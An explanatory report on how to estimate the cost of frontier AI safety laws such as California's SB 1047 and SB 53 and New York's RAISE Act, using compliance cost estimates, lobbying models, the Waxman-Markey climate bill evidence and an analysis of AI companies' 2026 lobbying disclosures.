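# Lobbying and compliance cost estimates as measures of how costly AI safety rules are

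## What makes a safety rule costly, and why the cost is hard to see

AI safety rules are laws and codes that require the companies building the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted such rules since 2024, and their requirements differ a great deal. An outsider reading one of these rules, such as a legislator in another state or a researcher, usually wants to know whether any company acts differently because of it. Readers can rarely tell from the text alone, because the answer also depends on what the companies were already doing.

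Foreign governments also want to know how much a safety rule costs, because a government that imposes real costs on its own AI companies gives some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. A rule that costs nothing gives no such evidence. An action too expensive to fake is called a "costly signal". Foreign governments cannot infer a state's intentions from what its companies do, because private firms lead much of the innovation and, as CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out, their incentives may differ from those of their home state.

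Most of the argument about cost has concerned a handful of texts. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have applied to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required them to secure and test those models, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a narrower law that Newsom signed a year later, requires frontier developers (companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report on their models and on serious incidents. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places nearly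 the same duties on the same companies. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, includes duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. A company can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that it meets those duties.

### Regulatory bite

The regulatory bite of a rule is how much it makes the companies it covers give up, compared with what they would have done without it. This is not the same as compliance cost, which is everything a company spends or forgoes in order to obey. A company that already tests its models spends money on testing whether or not a law requires it, so that money tells us nothing about the law. What matters is the incremental cost:

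incremental cost = compliance cost − cost of what the company would have done anyway

Suppose a developer already spends $30 million a year on testing its models, protecting them from theft and publishing reports about them. One legislature passes a forty-page law that requires all of this, plus an annual filing that costs $500,000 to prepare. The cost of compliance is $30.5 million, but the law adds only $500,000 to what the developer was already spending. Another legislature passes a one-sentence law forbidding the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk. The developer's lawyers can't be sure a court would allow its next model, so the company holds it back for two months, spends $5 million on extra tests and loses $40 million in sales to a competitor, for a total added cost of $45 million.

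SB 53 resembles the forty-page law in that it runs to thousands of words, but the legislature found that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry practice. A developer can also meet the reporting duty by putting the required information in a model card, which companies commonly publish with a new model anyway. When Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models and is covered by the law, endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Anthropic is an interested party, but the legislators had reached the same view. They also found that some developers reported less than others, so the burden varies by company, and a developer with no framework has much more to do than Anthropic.

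New York came close to enacting such a one-sentence rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Even if no sane company would release such a model, the ban could have been costly, because an attorney general and a court could have disagreed with the company about what was unreasonable, and a cautious company would have left a margin of safety. Nobody can say how much that margin would have cost, because the amended version of early 2026, the New York State Senate's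 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dropped the sentence from the developers' duties before any company had to comply with it.

### Where the cost comes from

A rule can burden a company in five ways: paperwork, substantive measures such as testing and security, delayed releases, expected penalties and liability, and options the company gives up.

Paperwork is the easiest cost to see, and for companies of this size it is probably the smallest. Under SB 53 a large developer reviews its framework every year, publishes a report with each new model, and sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, by default every three months. Some of the report's required content is trivial, such as the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports. Justine Gluck's *Comparison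 of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* says that large developers in New York must also file a statement of ownership, renew it every two years, and pay a share of what it costs the state to run the registration programme. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small for a firm with $500 million in revenue.

Substantive measures change how a company works, and they can cost far more. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against sophisticated, well-resourced attackers and to be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model under their control. It would also have required a yearly independent audit with access to unredacted material. SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe how it approaches the use of outside evaluators but need not hire any, and Justine Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor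 the amended RAISE Act mandates specific tests. SB 53's substantive burden comes from a clause that makes a large developer liable to a penalty if it breaks its own published framework. Each company therefore largely sets its own burden, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise less.

Delay matters because a company earns nothing from a model until it is on sale, and a few months can separate a leading model from an ordinary one. Small differences in a rule's wording have large effects on delay. SB 1047 would have required developers to complete one list of duties before training a model and another before releasing it, so an unfinished protocol would have stopped the work. SB 53 requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish the report and the model at the same time. If it was going to write a model card anyway, the law adds no delay.

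The expected cost of a penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue just over $500 million, one maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the chance of incurring it is one in ten, the expected cost is $100,000. This roughly limits the other costs too, because a company that cared only about money would not spend $5 million on a duty it could ignore at an expected cost of $100,000. Real companies also care about their reputations and their relations with regulators, so they may spend more than this limit. The size of the penalties is still some evidence of how far a legislature wants to push companies. The first text of New York's RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation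 and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, and an order to stop offering a model could cost a company far more than any of these penalties.

Liability for a catastrophe, unlike a fine for a missing document, is hard to price because it combines a tiny probability with an enormous sum. SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks. A catastrophe does not by itself trigger these penalties, though other law may still make the developer pay for the damage. SB 1047 aimed at the harm more directly, and Matt Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described it as imposing a form of liability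 on developers.

Outsiders most often miss the cost of giving up options. A rule that requires exactly what a company does today can still be costly, because the company can no longer stop. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic argued that the law, SB 53, prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. That freedom had some value, which would have been greatest in a close race. SB 53 does not remove it entirely. A large developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it mostly loses the ability to retreat unnoticed. Anthropic has also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from the framework it wrote for the law, and can presumably revise that policy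 more freely.

### The baseline moves

Estimating a rule's cost requires knowing what a company would have done without it, which can change over time. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without a legal requirement, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If that is right, a law that barely affects what companies do in 2026 could affect it a good deal by 2028, even if its text stays the same. Some companies may also have adopted voluntary frameworks partly because they expected legislation or hoped to prevent it. In that case, a comparison with their practice just before the law makes its effect look too small.

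Overlap between laws also makes the cost of each one hard to measure. Anthropic intends its compliance framework to serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, so most of the work is done once. For a company that already obeys SB 53, the RAISE Act adds registration, fees, a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for most reports of serious incidents, and a regulator with the power to write further rules. Its incremental cost looks small. But if New York had acted first, its law would have carried most of the cost and California's would have looked nearly free. Anyone who assesses such laws one at a time, taking the others as given, could conclude that none of them costs anything even where the whole set does, so it is better to state which other rules an estimate assumes.

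### Why nobody outside can measure it

Companies hold nearly all the data on compliance costs. These costs are spread across payrolls, computing bills and release schedules that companies do not publish, and a product that a company decided not to launch appears in no accounts. Measuring what a rule adds also requires knowing what a company was already doing, which is no easier to find out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of his veto, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. It listed safety and security practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information. The new laws will help somewhat, although they let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

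Companies also gain from skewing their cost estimates. A company that opposes a bill wants legislators to think it would be ruinous, while a company that supports the bill, or prefers it to a harsher one, wants them to think it would be cheap. Anthropic said in its comments on the working group's proposals that transparency can be a "low-cost, high-impact" measure if done thoughtfully. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it against the company's books. Public officials are not much better placed to estimate costs. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and might curtail innovation, but he gave no estimate of what it would have cost anyone.

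Compliance costs normally become easier to measure over time, because economists can compare estimates made before a rule takes effect (ex ante) with what companies actually spent (ex post). For frontier AI, there is hardly any record of such spending. SB 1047 never became law. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and California's first annual report on safety incidents is not due until 2027. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and received its final amendment in March 2026, but it does not take effect until January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's annual reports begin a year later. The incident data in both states' reports will be anonymised and aggregated, and neither law requires the reports to cover what companies spent on compliance.

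### Four kinds of indirect evidence

The cost of a safety rule can't be measured directly, so people use observable proxies. One is political spending, because companies that expect a rule to hurt them have a reason to pay lobbyists and fund election campaigns, and disclosure laws make part of that spending public. Another is what companies say about a bill in letters, testimony and public statements, as when OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047. Companies can make such statements at little expense, so the statements need careful reading.

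Whether a company signs a government's voluntary code, such as the EU's, is a different sort of evidence because it is an action rather than a statement. The company must weigh the code's cost against the benefit of signing, and its decision is public. Refusal suggests that the company expected some cost, though perhaps a political one. A signature is harder to interpret, since a company will readily sign a code that describes what it already does.

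Compliance cost estimates are the most direct of the four measures of how costly a rule is, and the only one that gives a figure in dollars. An analyst goes through the rule's text duty by duty, estimates the staff time, computing power and outside help each duty would take, and adds up the costs. The method works best for paperwork and worst for delay and lost options. If the analyst forgets to subtract what the company was already spending, the result is the total cost of compliance rather than the cost the rule adds.

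## Why lobbying should rise with a rule's cost

Lobbying intensity is how much a company or industry spends and does to influence one rule. It can stand in for the rule's cost only if companies lobby harder against rules that would cost them more. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020), which trained an algorithm to tell lobbied bills from the rest, draws on earlier research for the premise that whoever expects to profit most from a policy is likely to lobby hardest. But a company's spending also depends on how much its money can achieve and on who else is spending. A small model helps show how much these other factors matter.

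### One company and one bill

Suppose a company will lose an amount L if a bill passes. L is its stake, the change in the company's value if the bill becomes law. The company spends x on lobbying, which lowers the bill's chance of passing by

a · ln(1 + x/k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a measures how much influence money has over this bill, and k sets how quickly the returns diminish. Returns diminish because lobbyists presumably start with the legislators who are easiest to persuade. If a is 0.02 and k is $500,000, the first $500,000 lowers the chance of passage by 1.4 percentage points, and the next $500,000 lowers it by only 0.8 points.

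On average, lobbying saves the company L · a · ln(1 + x/k), and it costs x. Once the company has spent x, one more dollar saves it aL/(k + x) dollars. It should keep spending until that figure falls to one dollar, which happens when k + x = aL. So

best spending = aL − k, or zero if aL is smaller than k

With k at $0.5 million, the formula gives these results:

| Influence (a) | Stake (L) | Best spending | Fall in chance of passage |
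|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $100 million | $1.5 million | 2.8 points |
| 0.02 | $500 million | $9.5 million | 6.0 points |
| 0.002 | $100 million | nothing | none |
| 0.002 | $1 billion | $1.5 million | 0.3 points |

The case for the proxy rests on comparisons like the one between the top two rows, where influence is the same and a company with five times the stake spends about six times as much. But a company with a stake of $100 million and one with a stake of $1 billion can both spend $1.5 million if the second has a tenth of the influence. Spending therefore reflects the stake multiplied by the chance of influence, so an outsider who wants to estimate the stake from spending also needs some idea of how much influence the lobbying could have.

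A company's influence varies a great deal from bill to bill. Lobbying is worthwhile when a bill depends on two undecided senators, but a bill that is certain to pass or certain to fail attracts little money, even if it would ruin the industry. Influence also varies between companies, because some have an office in the capital or employ thousands of people in key legislators' districts. The safest comparison is between bills with similar prospects that the same company faced in the same legislature.

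A company's stake is even harder to infer when it spends nothing on lobbying, because we then know only that aL is no larger than k. Its stake could be as high as $25 million if a is 0.02, or $250 million if a is 0.002.

The formula also applies to a company that would gain from the bill. A company that stands to make $100 million spends the same $1.5 million if its money can raise the chance of passage as easily as an opponent's can lower it. Companies sometimes want to be regulated, for instance when a rule burdens their competitors more than them, so high lobbying spending doesn't prove that a rule hurts the company.

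### Who pays when several companies would lose

A safety rule usually covers several companies, and defeating it benefits them all, including any that spent nothing on the effort. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the spending to the others. This is the free-rider problem, which *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* credits Olson (1965) with explaining very clearly.

Suppose ten identical companies would each lose $100 million, a is 0.02, and legislators respond only to the industry's total spending, X. Each company counts only its own loss when deciding whether to spend another dollar, so that dollar is worth aL/(k + X) to it. Spending stops when X reaches aL − k, or $1.5 million, which is what one company would have spent alone. This total doesn't depend on the number of companies, so if they split it evenly, ten companies would pay $150,000 each and a hundred would pay $15,000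 each. But the ten companies would lose $1 billion together, and they would spend $19.5 million if a trade association could make them act as one.

Lobbying records are even more misleading when companies have unequal stakes. Say a rule would cost one company $500 million and nine others $100 million each. The large company wants total lobbying spending to reach $9.5 million, while each of the others would want it to reach only $1.5 million. Once the large company has spent $9.5 million, the others have no reason to add anything. Disclosure records would show one company spending heavily and nine spending nothing, although the nine would lose $900 million between them. A small developer's failure to lobby on a bill is therefore weak evidence that the bill would cost it little.

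Real companies don't do all their lobbying jointly. A company that lobbies for an exemption that fits only itself keeps the whole benefit, so it has no reason to free-ride on others' lobbying. The people a rule would protect do have that reason, because they share the benefit. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (2001) found in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* that the public spends little on seeking public goods from government. This is one reason the balance of lobbying for and against a safety rule is a poor guide to whether the rule is worth having.

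### The Waxman-Markey bill

The best test of lobbying as a measure of a rule's cost comes from climate policy. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 and died in the Senate a year later. *Political lobbying and climate policy* (Meng) reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) combined the lobbying records with estimates of how the bill would have changed each listed company's value.

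Lobbying records show how much a company spent but not whether it stood to gain or lose. The two economists told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that a company's own statements may be unreliable, so they used a prediction market instead. Traders bought and sold a contract that paid out if the United States adopted cap-and-trade by a certain date, so the contract's price showed roughly how likely they thought that was.

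Suppose the price implies a 40% chance of passage on Monday and 50% on Wednesday, and over those two days a company's shares fall 0.3% further than expected from the wider market's movement. If a ten-point rise in the probability of passage costs the company 0.3% of its value, certain passage would cost it about 3%. Repeating this over many days averages out the other news that moves share prices. The method works even if the bill never passes, because it only requires traders to change their estimates of the bill's chances.

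An earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014), sets out the method in full. It counted 459 companies that named the bill or related climate bills in their lobbying filings, of which 234 were listed. Meng estimated that the bill would have cut the total value of listed US companies by $150 billion, or about 1%. The prediction market was thinly traded, so a few large bettors could have distorted the price. The estimate barely changed when Meng used only busier days, or only days when neither of two large traders took part, but he could not completely rule out a bias.

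As the model predicts, the 2019 study found that companies spent more on lobbying when they expected the bill to change their value by more. The relationship was statistically significant, according to *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, from emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. But the link held for winners as well as losers, so ranking companies by their lobbying would not have shown which ones the bill would hurt most. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, Rode's institute at the University of Chicago, shows that the winners spent more in total than the losers. The journalist Jeff McMahon lists the largest spenders on each side in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. The top two, General Electric with $53.7 million and the utility PG&E with $49.7 million, both stood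 to gain, while the biggest spender among the losers was FedEx, with $35.8 million.

So the study supports using lobbying to measure how much a company has at stake, but not whether it stands to gain or lose. Meng had already used lobbying this way in 2014. He had no share prices for unlisted companies, so he inferred their stakes from their lobbying, which gave him "the magnitude but not the sign" of each one. Because he didn't know which of them would gain and which would lose, his estimate of the bill's total cost to all companies ranged from $70 billion to $240 billion.

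Lobbying spending is also only a rough measure of the size of a company's stake. Among listed companies in the same sector, Meng found that 1% more lobbying went with an expected change in value that was 0.36% larger for winners and 0.45% larger for losers, a difference that was not statistically significant. At those rates, a company that spent ten times as much as another had a stake only two to three times as large. In the model, stake and spending should rise almost proportionally once spending is well above k. One likely reason for the gap is that companies differ in influence. Another is that each filing gives a single total for all the issues it lists, so some of the money went on other bills.

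The causation may also run the other way. In the model, companies spend more on lobbying because they have more at stake, whereas Meng's 2014 paper treated the same correlation as a return on lobbying, with companies that spent more getting better treatment under the bill. That is quite possible for a bill that gave out valuable free permits. A company that won a generous allocation by lobbying would have both high lobbying spending and a large expected gain, but the lobbying would have caused part of that gain.

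Meng and Rode's best-known estimate is that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% in EPIC's account. Lobbying by the two sides did not cancel out because firms that stood to lose from the bill got more influence per dollar. They suggested to Gabbatiss that losers may be better at organising or at gathering information on what a policy would do, but they lacked the data to tell which explanation was right. This further complicates the proxy, because if opponents have more influence per dollar, an opponent who spends the same amount as a supporter has a smaller stake.

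The 13-point estimate is less certain than the link between spending and stakes, which requires only the lobbying records and the market prices. The estimate also depends on a game-theoretic model of how lobbying works, and the bill's prospects changed for many reasons at once. McMahon notes that the researchers could not be certain of the effects of the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party or the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority.

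### From a climate bill to AI rules

Waxman-Markey was a nearly ideal case for using lobbying as a proxy for cost, and AI safety rules are a much harder one. Waxman-Markey affected hundreds of companies across the economy, so a few outliers could not hide the pattern. A frontier AI law covers only a handful, so one company with an unusually well-funded Washington office can make a rule look costly. A correlation that holds on average across 234 companies is also weak evidence about any one of them.

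The stakes were also very large, whereas a law like SB 53 mostly requires large developers to do what they already do, so its added cost may be close to or below the point at which lobbying becomes worthwhile. The model predicts no lobbying spending below that point, so lobbying spending can't be used to distinguish a rule that costs nothing from one that costs $20 million.

AI companies also have reason to lobby against a state bill if other legislatures might copy it, and this lobbying makes the bill look costlier than it is. Suppose a Californian rule would cost a company only $20 million, but passing it would raise the chance of a national version, costing $480 million, by 25 percentage points. The company's stake in the Californian bill is then $20 million plus a quarter of $480 million, or $140 million. With a at 0.02 and k at $0.5 million, it spends $2.3 million on lobbying. If it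 expected no other legislature to copy the rule, it would spend nothing. An outsider who inferred the Californian rule's own cost from the $2.3 million would estimate $140 million, seven times the true figure.

Lobbying reflects what a company believes a rule will cost. An electricity company in 2009 knew its emissions and could guess at a permit price. A frontier developer has to guess what models it will want to release in two years, whether a court would call them unreasonably risky and how far ahead its competitors will be. If its lawyers read the bill too pessimistically, it will spend more on lobbying than the rule's actual cost would justify. That spending is still decent evidence of how worried the company is, which may be what a legislator counting votes most wants to know.

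### Why companies spend so little

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government could give or take away. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million, while public spending and regulatory costs ran to hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained three decades later. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. The sugar industry gave $192,000 before a 1985 vote that preserved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. About 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee (PAC), through which a company's managers pool donations to candidates.

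Low lobbying spending doesn't show that a rule would cost a company little. Evidence from American politics suggests that a company that spends $1 million on a bill can easily have $1 billion at stake. Lobbying on Waxman-Markey, for example, came to less than half a percent of the $150 billion that listed companies stood to lose on balance.

Some of the gap is unsurprising. In the model, even a fully rational company spends at most a fraction a of its stake, which is 2% if a is 0.02. The comparisons also exaggerate some of the stakes. A defence company's stake is only the profit on its contracts that politics could plausibly take away. But these explanations don't fit the sugar case, because the $5 billion was a transfer from consumers to producers, and by one estimate the vote would have gone the other way without the industry's money. If a few thousand dollars could buy a legislator's vote,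 sugar producers should have spent far more, and other industries should have quickly copied them.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think the money buys much less than such estimates imply. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how PAC contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. In their own analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's voting score on business issues by at most two points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than thirty. When they looked only at changes in each legislator's score over time, the effect of contributions disappeared. In the model, this means a is tiny. If that is the full explanation, lobbying is still a proxy for a rule's cost, but a weaker one. Companies spend little, but those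 with more at stake still spend more, so comparisons between them are useful if their influence is similar.

The same authors argue that most campaign money is unrelated to what donors stand to gain or lose from policy. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections. They gave $115 on average, and seem to have given for the reasons people give to charity. The top executives of a dozen large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns. Such donations rise with income and with the closeness of the race, so they are poor evidence of what any particular rule costs. Lobbying spending is better evidence because, unlike most donations, it can usually be matched to the issues it is meant to influence. Interest groups also spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998,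 ten times what their PACs gave.

*Where are the Rent Seekers?* reports that Tullock's answers were free-riding and political accountability. Free-riding makes an industry's total lobbying depend on the stake of its most exposed member, as in the example of the ten companies. Accountability limits how much politicians can do for a donor before voters punish them, which is another reason for a to be small.

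The most serious problem for the proxy is that companies can get their way without paying. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent if she refuses to support it. If she believes the threat, she gives in and the group keeps its money. An earlier draft, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2004), showed that in a close enough race both candidates end up supporting the group and neither receives anything. The groups with the most credible threats may therefore have the least recorded spending. When a company spends little, an observer can't tell whether it had little at stake or had already won unless they also look at what happened to the bill.

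### Rules that nobody proposes

The threat of lobbying works best when it keeps a rule from being proposed. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) considers a government agency that writes rules for an industry that would prefer none. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry lobbies to weaken it before it becomes final. Lobbying costs the industry money, and it also burdens the agency, for example with time in court or trouble with legislators.

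Suppose the agency wants a rule of strength 10, and pushing a proposal down by some amount costs the industry the square of that amount. If the agency doesn't mind being lobbied, it proposes 20, the industry pushes it down by 10, and the agency gets the rule it wanted. If each unit of lobbying costs the agency 8, it proposes 12 and ends up with 6. If each unit costs it 20, it proposes nothing, and the industry has no reason to lobby. Lobbying falls from 10 to 6 to 0 across these cases as the outcome gets better for the industry, but the agency's preferred rule would cost the industry the same amount in all three. Someone who used lobbying as a proxy for that cost would wrongly conclude that it was falling.

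Groll and O'Halloran's result is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often agencies or legislators hold back in this way. But it is easy to imagine a legislator who considers a bill requiring a government licence to train a frontier AI model, hears from colleagues that the industry would fight it as hard as it could, and introduces a reporting requirement instead. The disclosure records would then accurately show modest lobbying on reporting and none on licences, even though licensing was the more expensive rule.

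Lobbying records cover only the rules that somebody thought worth proposing, and the most costly rules are the most likely to be missing. If a government's AI bills attract little opposition, companies may not mind regulation, or legislators may have learned not to propose rules that companies would fight. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the records, such as early drafts, interviews with legislative staff, and measures that safety researchers keep recommending but no legislator has introduced.

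## Measuring lobbying and election spending

No disclosure system in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels shows what a company spent on a single rule. Anyone who wants that figure has to build it from totals that cover many rules, and the honest result is usually a range. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose the rule and the period in which companies could still influence it, usually from the first published text to the final one.
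2. Find the records for the government that was writing the rule. Spending in Washington is a poor guide to a fight in Sacramento.
3. Use each company's own report where it has filed one. Add an outside lobbying firm's report only if its client has not.
4. Check which accounting method each company used, and don't rank companies that used different ones.
5. List the subjects in each report, and work out the least and the most the company could have spent on the rule.
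6. Compare the total with what the same company spent before anyone proposed the rule.
7. Record election spending separately, with the rule's supporters and opponents in different columns.

### What companies have to disclose

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500. Each report gives one total, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and names the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't divide the money among the bills or, as Exame (2026) points out, show whether the company was for or against a listed subject.

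Companies can calculate the lobbying total they report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act in two ways. Method A uses the Act's definitions. It covers federal lobbying, including research and planning for meetings, outside firms' fees, and the part of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. Method C uses the tax code's definition of lobbying costs that a company can't deduct. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010) that Method A leaves out state lobbying and grassroots lobbying (campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators), while Method C leaves out many contacts with federal officials outside Congress. A company must use the same method for the full calendar year.

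Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying Congress, $600,000 lobbying Commerce Department officials who are too junior to count under the tax code, and $400,000 lobbying California's state government. It would report $1.6 million under Method A and $1.4 million under Method C. The $1.4 million includes the California spending, but nobody outside the company could tell how much, because the House guidance forbids companies that use Method C from subtracting state lobbying.

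Outside lobbying firms file their own reports for each client. A company that uses Method A has already included their fees, so adding the firms' reports to the company's counts the same money twice. Adding trade associations' spending can cause the same problem. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data centre developers, spent $360,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. Members that use Method A should already have included the part of their dues that paid for this lobbying.

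California also requires quarterly reports. A company that employs lobbyists there lists the bills it lobbied on and separately reports its payments to its own lobbyists, its payments to outside firms, and its spending on other efforts to influence decisions. It doesn't break these amounts down by bill, so its report can show that it lobbied on SB 53 but not how much it spent doing so. For SB 1047 and SB 53, these filings matter more than the federal ones because a federal total under Method A leaves out lobbying on state bills. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, claims that Google is spending millions to shape Sacramento's AI rules. If so, that spending should appear in Google's California reports.

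Companies that lobby for themselves report their yearly costs to the EU Transparency Register as an estimated range, such as €900,000 to €999,999, and list the EU proposals they try to influence. The register doesn't split the estimate among those proposals, and it doesn't cover lobbying of national governments, which also help to decide EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group in Brussels, uses these entries to calculate totals for the technology industry. The totals cover everything from online advertising to competition policy, so they can't show what companies spent on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The meeting lists published by European Commissioners and senior officials are a better source for a single policy, because they give the date and subject of each meeting. The number of meetings on the Code is a measure of lobbying effort, but it doesn't show how much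 companies spent.

### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, each set a company record for federal lobbying spending between July and September 2026. Infobae compared their filings, which show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, or $5.79 million together. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined figure at about $7.5 million.

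POGO also calculated that spending had risen 22% since the second quarter, which implies a total of about $6.1 million for that quarter. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the companies' own figures for the same period, and they fall short by a similar amount:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million | +$0.90 million |
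| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | +$0.14 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | $1.53 million | +$0.33 million |
| Sum of the three | $4.42 million | $5.79 million | +$1.37 million |
| POGO's total | about $6.1 million | about $7.5 million | about +$1.4 million |
| Gap | about $1.7 million | about $1.7 million | almost none |

Accounting differences can't fully explain the gap, although Infobae attributes it to Nvidia using the tax-code definition while Anthropic and OpenAI used the Act's. Each company's filing already reflects the definition it used, and the three reported amounts add up to $5.79 million, so POGO must have counted something else as well.

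The most likely explanation for the gap is that outside lobbying firms file separate reports. Congress.wiki, an unofficial database, shows that one such firm, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 across four filings for its work for Anthropic. Lobbying firms often charge a regular retainer, which would also explain why the gap hardly changed between the two quarters.

Nvidia's figures suggest the same thing. Infobae reports that Nvidia's quarterly spending grew by 53.5%, but the company's own filings imply 72%. Adding about $430,000 to each quarter lowers the growth rate to 53.5%, as would happen if Infobae's figures included steady payments to outside firms. Nvidia's 2025 total also differs by source, at $6 million in Infobae and $4.9 million in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

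If this explanation is right, POGO counted a good deal of money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already included their outside firms' fees. Nvidia is a partial exception because of its accounting method. Outside firms have to use the Act's definitions, so their reports can include lobbying of federal officials that Nvidia was allowed to leave out, and some of their fees may be missing from its $2.15 million. The $5.79 million total is still the better estimate, though it mixes two definitions of lobbying. Because the definitions differ, Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic is meaningless.

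### Dividing up one filing

How much of this money went on safety rules for frontier models? Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, when it spent $1.97 million, lists 25 distinct subjects under seven issue codes. They fall into these groups:

| Group | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General AI policy | 3 | Legislation, regulations and standards; oversight; reliability, cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security |
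| Chips, exports and distillation (training a model on another model's output) | 6 | Export controls and distillation; distillation again; the AI Diffusion Rule; the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts |
| Defence and security | 7 | Procurement and acceptable use; the yearly defence and intelligence bills; two bills on military AI; one on critical infrastructure; the AI National Security Safeguards Act |
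| Jobs | 4 | Workforce and economy; three bills on AI's economic effects |
| Children and consumers | 2 | The GUARD and KIDS Acts |
| Other | 3 | Energy infrastructure; health care; the federal budget |

Two of the 25 subjects could cover rules like those in SB 53: "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and "Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Both are vague and may have concerned something else, such as standards for the AI that government agencies buy, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is the full $1.97 million, because a company can list a bill after very little work on it, and the other 23 subjects might have taken almost no time.

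An equal split gives a figure between these bounds, but the answer depends on how the analyst splits:

| Assumption | Spending on frontier safety rules |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | $0 |
| Equal shares for the seven issue codes, then for the subjects under each | about $76,000 |
| Equal shares for all 25 subjects, two of them relevant | about $158,000 |
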